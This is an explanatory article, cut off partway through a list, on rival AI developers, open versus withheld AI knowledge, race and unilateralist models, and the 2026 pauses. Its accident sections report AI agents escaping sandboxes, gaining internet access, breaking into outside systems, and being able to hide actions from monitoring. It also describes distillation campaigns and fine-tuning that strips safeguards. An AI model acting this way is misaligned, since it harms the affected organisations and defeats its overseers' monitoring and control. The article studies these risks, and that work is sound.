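# Competing AI developers and the containment of dangerous AI knowledge

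## What AI knowledge consists of and how it spreads

Several companies, governments and research groups are building powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They draw on the same published research and add their own discoveries, some of which they keep secret. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether this makes it more likely that someone will build a system that does serious harm, and whether restricting the spread of research, code and trained models would reduce that risk.

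In this debate, AI knowledge is everything that helps someone build a powerful AI system, from a one-line idea to a finished model. Containment means keeping that knowledge from spreading, through silence, trade secrecy, law or computer security. (AI safety researchers also use the word for confining a running AI system so that it cannot act on the outside world, which is a separate problem.) Openness means releasing the knowledge to the public.

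Suppose a team finds an algorithmic insight, a technique that lets it train a much more capable model with the same chips and data, while other teams are working on the same problem. If the team publishes, its competitors can use the technique, including careless ones, and so can any group that wants to do harm, but outside researchers can also examine it for dangers the team missed. If the team keeps the technique secret, it holds a lead until somebody else has the same idea, and it cannot tell whether that will take a month or five years. Another team may already have the idea and be keeping it secret too.

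The team could also describe the idea in a paper and hold back the code, or sell access to the resulting model and publish nothing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions" because a laboratory can be open to different degrees about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Even the most open laboratories of the time were far from the maximum, which he pictured as always-on webcams and microphones that let outsiders follow research meetings. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good, while openness about code and science might tighten a race between developers.

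Bostrom's list has no separate entry for weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Eight years later, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) made them central to the argument about openness.

### The layers of AI knowledge

A recipient can do something different with each layer, and lacks something different.

| Layer | What a recipient can do with it | What the recipient still needs |
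|---|---|---|
| Idea | Try it in their own training runs | A working implementation, experiments to show that it helps, computing power |
| Paper | Repeat the reported experiments and build on them | Code, the details that the paper omits, computing power |
| Code | Run and alter the method without rewriting it | Data, good settings, computing power for training |
| Training recipe (stages, data mixture, settings) | Skip much of the trial and error | Code, data, engineers, computing power for a full training run |
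| Data | Train a model on the same material | Code, a recipe, computing power for training |
| Weights | Run the model, retrain it on new material, copy it | Computing power to run it, far less than training took |
| Tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice) | Diagnose a failing training run, guess which settings to try | Machines, data and colleagues |

Every row lists computing power, though the last includes it under "machines". Economists call ideas and software non-rival goods because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Chips are rival goods, since a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to others. But Bostrom pointed out that putting somebody else's idea into practice takes time and effort, so its originator may enjoy a period of effective monopoly even after telling everyone about it. Companies do original research partly to keep their staff able to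 absorb what others find. If the team in the example publishes its technique, rivals that already have experienced engineers and a large stock of chips will therefore benefit first, and a small malicious group may get very little from it.

Weights are an exception to this pattern, because someone else has already paid for the training. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on material they choose, at small cost. They cannot rebuild it from scratch with the weights alone. Özcan and colleagues note that this would require the training code and data, which many supposedly "open" releases leave out. A model whose weights anyone may download is therefore called an open-weight model, whether or not the rest is public. "Open source", as the term is usually used in software and science, implies that much more is public.

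Users can fine-tune a model to undo the developer's precautions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that anyone who holds the weights can switch off filters outside the model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot monitor this or recall the copies. Licence terms are a weak substitute for technical control. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use.

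Open-weight models vary enormously in the hardware they need. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, some were about 400 times the size of others. Small models can run on an ordinary computer, but others need a costly server to run at full strength, and these matter most for the danger under discussion.

### Who builds frontier systems, and who releases weights

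The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 American and Chinese companies dominate it. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) lists the models that US security agencies counted among the country's most advanced: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The Chinese developers closest behind include Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM; the company goes by Zhipu in China), MiniMax and Xiaomi (MiMo).

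The four American companies keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models over the internet, while the models stay on machines the developers control. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the reasoning model that became well known in early 2025. Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi, the French company Mistral, and Meta, with its Llama 4 series, have also released weights. A company's position on openness can change over time and can differ between models it offers at the same time. In 2017 Bostrom described the newly founded OpenAI as having openness built into its brand. OpenAI now keeps the weights of its flagship GPT models closed but gives away those of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

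### The routes by which knowledge moves

The most obvious way AI knowledge spreads is through publication. Researchers present at conferences, post papers on public servers and sometimes release their code, which makes the work easier to reproduce. They also benefit personally, because a publication record shows future employers what they can do. Bostrom thought this motive was strongest among the most able young researchers, so a company that wants to hire them has a reason to let them publish even when secrecy would be more profitable.

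Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. Even a researcher who takes no files may bring tacit knowledge, including a memory of what failed, which papers seldom record. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns among the important channels for ideas. A company that forbids publication may increase this movement if its best researchers leave for somewhere that allows it.

Theft and leaks both give the recipient an exact copy of code, data or weights. A thief, either an outside intruder or an employee with a password, copies the files for a particular beneficiary, while a leak makes them public, by accident or against the owner's wishes. In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of taking American intellectual property to build its model Kimi K3. That accusation was about distillation, which differs from theft in this sense because the weights never leave the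 owner's machines. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) covers the researchers who disputed the accusation.

Independent discovery occurs when two teams working on the same problem with similar tools reach the same answer without contact. Secrecy, law and computer security do not prevent this, so keeping a finding secret can delay its spread only until another team reaches it independently.

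### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, an announcement of 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation attacks on Claude. According to Anthropic, the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent.

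Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Individual prompts looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt.

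The campaigns collected more than answers. Some prompts had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished response, which yields training text for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade responses against a rubric. Such grades can serve as the score in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. In terms of the layers, distillation produces data and can also replace part of the training recipe. Distillation can also shift quickly to a new model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

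The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accused and used the same announcement to argue for American controls on chip exports. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign "with high confidence" through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but the announcement did not include the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. CNN asked the three accused companies for comment, and its report, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), included no reply from any of them. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar charge against DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

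The accusation about Kimi K3 drew fuller answers in the summer. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American charge had no evidence behind it and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. The short interval is some reason to doubt that a Chinese model is a copy of the newest American one, but a poor reason to doubt that its makers distilled an older one or, if Anthropic's description of MiniMax is right, that they switched to the newest during training.

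On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies said that Chinese developers had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". AP reported that Beijing called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a common practice. Anthropic then published a longer report that named at least seven Chinese laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, roughly nine times the February total for all three companies. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond.

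Counts of exchanges measure traffic, and nobody outside the accused companies can say how much ability their models gained from it. This uncertainty matters for export-control policy. When DeepSeek came close to the leading American models in early 2025 with less computing power, many observers took it as a sign that clever methods can make up for missing chips and that export controls had failed. Anthropic argues that such advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and that the controls still have an effect because large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Both explanations can be partly true of the same model, and nobody can tell from its published test scores how much each contributed.

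Distillation makes containment harder because competitors can copy a model's abilities if its developer sells access to it, even if the developer has published nothing. Defences do seem to help. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to distil the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found it too hard and turned to Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

### Two meanings of a hostile system

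People who fear that competition will produce a hostile AI system have two dangers in mind. One is misuse, in which the system does serious harm because its users direct it to. The other is a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and does harm that nobody asked for.

Misuse is already routine on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse, among other things. To limit misuse, a developer can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but only while it holds the weights. Withholding dangerous knowledge also helps, to the extent that would-be misusers could not get it some other way.

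Checking customers does little to protect against AI systems with unintended aims, because the fault lies in the system and its developers may not know about it. Even a well-meaning company with excellent security can build such a system in complete secrecy. Testing helps, as do time to act on the results and good safety methods for everyone who trains powerful models. This is an argument for sharing safety methods widely. Containing dangerous knowledge helps more indirectly, by limiting how many developers are able to make the mistake.

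Releasing a model's weights gives misusers access to the model and lets well-meaning users do damage by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training in ways that standard tests often failed to catch. But release also lets outsiders examine the model's internals. According to Casper and colleagues, DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent researchers to do safety work on a model close to the frontier without asking its maker's permission.

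## Why several competing developers may be more dangerous than one

Each additional developer is one more group that can misjudge what is safe to release, and one more rival that the others may cut corners to beat. Misjudgement can do harm even if every developer means well and none of them cares who wins.

### One mistaken optimist is enough

Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same technique and each has to decide whether to publish it. All five want only what is best for the world. If publication would do more harm than good, one laboratory that misjudges this can still make the technique public, even if the other four judge correctly and keep quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported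 a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, an initiative has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each agent sees that value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the result is above zero. Let p be the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one. The chance that all N agents get it right is then (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

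P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's example, the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An agent goes wrong only if its error is greater than +1, so p is about 0.16. P is about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. P rises because the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and that estimate tends to lie further above the truth as the number of agents grows. This happens even though none of the agents is reckless and their estimates are right on average. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it, and so pays too much.

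AI developers are less independent and less altruistic than the agents in the model. They read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes. If ten developers always made the same mistake, the chance of a bad release would stay at 16 per cent. Commercial interest, however, increases the risk. If the prospect of profit or fame adds 0.5 to every estimate, each agent's chance of going ahead rises to 31 per cent, and at least one of five independent agents will go ahead 84 per cent of the time. These percentages illustrate how the danger can grow with the number of developers, but they are not forecasts for any real group of companies.

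The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, because one mistaken pessimist can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. Similarly, a single developer that wrongly thinks a joint pause in AI development is harmful can spoil it by carrying on.

### What well-meaning developers could do about it

The simplest remedy is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is hard with dangerous knowledge, because a laboratory cannot ask its rivals whether an algorithmic insight is safe to publish without telling them something about it. It also may not know which rivals have had the same idea.

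An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. The answer is usually lower than the agent's first estimate, so the agent should go ahead only if that estimate clears a higher bar. For initiatives whose true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best bar is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. In the case above, a bar of 1 cuts the chance that one of four agents launches the harmful initiative from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. An initiative with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time. However, the agents have to guess how many others are in their position, and they seldom have such precise numbers for real decisions.

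The remaining remedy is for each agent to defer to a law, a custom or a vote. The paper summarises this as "comply in action, defy in thought". An agent may go on believing that the majority is wrong, but does not act on that belief. With five agents and the same harmful initiative, the initiative goes ahead only 3 per cent of the time under a majority vote, against 58 per cent if each agent acts alone. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though few groups would accept that rule.

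It is less obvious who should vote. A vote among those able to act leaves out everyone else the decision affects. It also leaves out those who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea, which tilts the result towards going ahead. Some participants may want a vote while intending to ignore the result. Deferring to national law has a further weakness when developers work in several countries, because the same problem then arises among the countries, and the most permissive one decides for everybody.

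Some history counts against this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would be wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have made history go better, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies pressed people so strongly to conform that the curse may have offset this pressure and brought independent action closer to the right amount. They think the pressure is weaker now that scientists win prizes for originality.

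*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the concession further. It argues that the pressure to conform is still strong, because dissenters lose promotions and funding, and in some places their freedom. According to the post, people already understand the dangers of sharing weapons technology, and well-meaning people acting alone contribute little to those dangers. It says that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. Some readers replied that recent technologies can do irreversible damage on a global scale, which one person acting alone could seldom do in earlier centuries. This reply has some force for the release of a very capable model's weights, which the developer cannot recall, but much less for an ordinary research paper.

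### A race that rewards cutting corners

Developers also want to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

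A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little.

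The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is easiest if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose there are n teams, all with safety level s, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

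s = µ / (e × n)

with s capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risks. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up, divided by e and also capped at 1.

Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of s = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, which means they take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 therefore chooses 0.25, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The average chance of disaster across all possible pairs of teams is 33 per cent.

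Now suppose both capabilities are public, at 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team would score 1.2 if it dropped all its precautions, so the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 if it wants to be sure of winning. It wins, but has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, even though it is a strong team. Across all pairs, the chance of disaster averages 42 per cent.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for the same µ with more teams or less enmity:

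| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is that a larger field can be safer when capability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With a µ of 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

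Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities increased the danger. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest. At high enmity, public knowledge is worse than private knowledge, because even a strong team skimps on safety when it knows a rival is close behind. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

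"Knowledge" here means knowing how capable a rival is. A developer can reveal its capability without explaining how it achieved it, and companies that keep their weights and methods secret still advertise their test scores. Sharing methods, by contrast, makes the teams more alike. In the model, this roughly corresponds to a lower µ, which raises the risk whatever the teams know about each other.

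### When disclosure calms a race

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. They model two states, each of which has a score, k, equal to its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability

exp(m × k1) / (exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2))

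The number m, called decisiveness, determines how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 or 53 per cent of the time if m is 1, about 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. When m is low, giving up some safety would risk a disaster for a very small gain in a state's chance of winning, so the state keeps its precautions.

Danger generally rises with decisiveness, which also affects whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous until m reaches 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that. As in the earlier model, states that know nothing are at least as safe as states that know only their own capability.

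Disclosure can help because it may show that the gap is wide. The laggard then sees that cutting corners will not close the gap, and the leader sees that it has time for precautions. Secrecy can leave a state believing it is behind when it is ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

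The Sputnik launch that year had the opposite effect. It publicly showed a Soviet lead that the United States could hope to close, and the Americans stepped up their delayed satellite programme and launched four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model. The cases make it plausible that disclosure can have either effect, but they cannot establish which is more common.

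In another version of the paper's model, the loser can also cause accidents. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know about capabilities, because each state's own precautions protect it less, so it takes fewer of them. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and enmity is at its maximum, states that know nothing about capabilities may choose only half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause accidents. This version is closer to present-day AI, where several companies run powerful systems at once and an accident can happen before anyone wins the race.

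The disagreement about public and private knowledge is therefore mainly about how much luck affects who wins. If a slightly better developer is almost sure to win and the rivals are hostile, discovering that they are close in capability is dangerous. If chance matters a lot, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, the degree to which a lead in capability determines the winner, to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works. Frontier models are largely improvements on earlier models, which suggests high decisiveness. But it is unclear what a developer wins by being slightly ahead, since competitors have so far been able to keep competing.

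Other assumptions matter too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. In a summary of their work for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to change their minds too much because of any single model, including theirs.

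### Losing the option to pause

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness contains a simpler argument about close races. Suppose a team finishes a powerful system but needs six more months to build and test the controls that make it safe, which it could not have done earlier because the controls depend on the details of the system. A team with a year's lead can wait and still be ahead, but one with a month's lead will lose its place if it waits, perhaps to somebody less careful. A team with a small lead faces the same problem if the safe version of its system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

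Bostrom argued that openness about science and code makes a race closer, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. A larger group is also more likely to include a developer willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and less likely to agree on a common pause. A developer with a long lead can wait, but it may instead use the lead to get further ahead.

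Anthropic reasoned similarly when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to precautions that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made this commitment more conditional. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

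Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. Its working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a race against a close and careless rival, the situation that worried Bostrom.

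The change was narrower than some headlines suggested. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any precaution already in place. Anthropic also says in its document that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Its concern is therefore a prediction by a company with a commercial reason to keep going, rather than a record of what happened to a developer that stopped.

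### The pauses of 2026

Later that year both leading American developers did slow down. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company again stopped training its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) try to break out so that it could find and repair weaknesses. It resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

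Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory in January.

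Companies can evidently pause even in a competitive race. But eleven days and six weeks are much shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures that would have been hard to ignore. OpenAI also said its September pause set it back against competitors, though Business Standard gives no figure for this. These pauses don't show whether a company would stop for half a year while a rival was weeks behind.

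The developers' own statements suggest that they would rather not slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September, after an essay by Amodei, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory slow down at any time. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stand in the way of slowing down together.

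Rivals that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the article on Anthropic's delay, explains that such an agreement could count as a cartel and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement, and the companies were renewing their appeals.

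If a company could pause alone without losing much, it would have less reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, so the appeals fit Bostrom's argument. But they also fit less flattering explanations. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. UA.News cites an editor at Semafor who thinks a slowdown would suit the laboratories financially, because each more capable model costs much more than the last. The appeals are therefore only modest evidence that competition prevents a longer pause. How the companies act when a pause would hurt them would be better evidence, but there was none of this kind in 2026.

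### Accidents at the leading developers

The breaches that led to OpenAI's pauses were part of a wider pattern in 2026 of AI agents entering outside organisations' systems without authorisation. UA.News, citing Euronews, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into government websites in the United States and Australia and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

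Two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it relies on in production, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

These accidents happened at companies with large budgets and their own safety researchers, so careless newcomers are not the only source of danger. The race models are also too simple here, because the harm occurred during testing and development, well before any developer had won the race.

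The reports are much weaker evidence of how many accidents there are. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the number of organisations it notified, and a single incident can affect several organisations. The figure also comes from the company's review of its own records. A developer that had not done such a review would have nothing to disclose and might therefore appear safer. Outsiders cannot calculate accident rates or compare developers without knowing how many agents each company ran and how closely it monitored them.

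The reports also do not show that competition caused the accidents. A company without rivals can also misconfigure a network. More developers would create more chances for something to go wrong, and the formula for the unilateralist's curse applies here as well. If each developer had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent with five developers. This comparison understates the single developer's risk, though, if it would run as many agents as the other five together. In that case, merging the companies might reduce the pressure to hurry without greatly reducing the number of opportunities for accidents.

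### Whether rival systems would check one another

Some people argue that several developers are safer than one. If controls fail on the only very powerful AI system, nothing of similar strength can stop it. But if several companies have built comparable systems, those still under human control may be able to contain one that escapes. Having several developers would also avoid concentrating so much power in one company or government.

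Bostrom considered the argument that other AI systems could contain one that fails, and found it weak as a case for openness. If developers start from the same published code, or make small changes to the same model, a fault in the controls may appear in every copy, and the systems meant to contain the failure will fail too. Openness makes such copying easier, so it may increase the number of systems while making them more alike. Bostrom thought its overall effect on diversity was ambiguous.

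Distillation could have a similar effect, because a model distilled from a competitor's model may pick up some of its mistakes along with its abilities. How much this has happened among the leading models is unclear.

AI systems with different flaws could still do harm together. Bostrom mentions the "flash crash", in which simple trading programs interacted in ways their makers had not expected. More sophisticated systems might fail in stranger ways, or cooperate against human interests. The Tribune reported that in OpenAI's tests after the September incident, agents found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. The company had set them to look for weaknesses, so the result does not show what they would do unprompted. It does suggest that separating systems is harder than it looks, and separation matters to any plan that uses one AI system to monitor another.

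Even a stable balance of power among AI systems might not protect people. Bostrom compared people in that situation to the other human species that once lived alongside *Homo sapiens*. Competition among the many modern humans did little to help those species survive. He thought the balance could protect people if systems built by different developers had different goals, if none could seize control alone or with allies, and if they competed to serve people much as companies compete for customers. But companies compete under laws that a state can enforce, and Bostrom doubted that the balance would last without a state strong enough to regulate the systems.

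If variety among systems helps, a single developer might provide it deliberately by building several systems and keeping them equal in strength. But one developer's systems would probably resemble each other more than those of separate companies working in secret, so they would be more likely to fail in the same way. The strongest argument for many developers as a safeguard therefore depends on them using different methods and not copying each other, so it gives little support to publishing everything.

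## The case for restricting the spread of AI research

Proposals to restrict AI knowledge range from a treaty that bans whole areas of research to just a safety test before a developer releases a very capable model. The argument for restriction has four steps, and opponents differ on which they reject.

| Step | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Some AI knowledge makes a hostile system much cheaper to build. | People who doubt that AI could do catastrophic harm, and people who think chips matter more than ideas |
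| Nobody can take the knowledge back after its release. | Hardly anyone, in the case of weights on the open internet, though some researchers hope to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release |
| Safety methods lag behind, and wider release makes this worse. | Supporters of open models, who think that outside scrutiny improves safety and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers |
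| Even a temporary delay is therefore valuable. | People who expect rivals to rediscover a withheld result quickly, and people who fear that restraint would concentrate power or help a worse developer |

### What a delay is for

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, explains the case for delay in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* At each stage of AI development, people need time to make sure the next generation of systems will be safe. If they run out of time, they fail, even if a few more years of work would have solved the problem. AI systems may eventually do most of the safety research, but they will need time for it too. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who admits humanity might need to slow down to survive, but still rejects slowing down, is in effect planning to die in the cases where slowing down is necessary.

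Suppose a careless group could use a new technique a year after its publication, but would need four years to discover it independently. Keeping the technique secret gives everyone else three more years. If safety researchers need two years to learn how to control the systems that the technique makes possible, the delay may prevent a disaster. If they need ten, the delay only postpones it. If the group would discover the technique independently in eighteen months, secrecy gains only six months.

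Carlsmith uses an example of two countries racing towards superintelligence to answer the common objection that restraint is pointless because rivals will carry on regardless. Each country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it gets there first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has a good reason to rush too. But if it expects its rival to go slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the advantage of winning. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, both countries may be content to go slowly as long as each believes the other is doing so. The argument fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government will rush anyway.

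Carlsmith supports restraint but lists several ways it could backfire. International controls tend to concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and a clumsy pause could give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a political backlash. Progress that builds up during a pause might also arrive all at once, before society has had a chance to adapt.

### A treaty against some AI research

The broadest proposal is a treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such a system, possibly for decades, until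 researchers knew how to build one safely.

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing power it needs
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, or for getting around the treaty's limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
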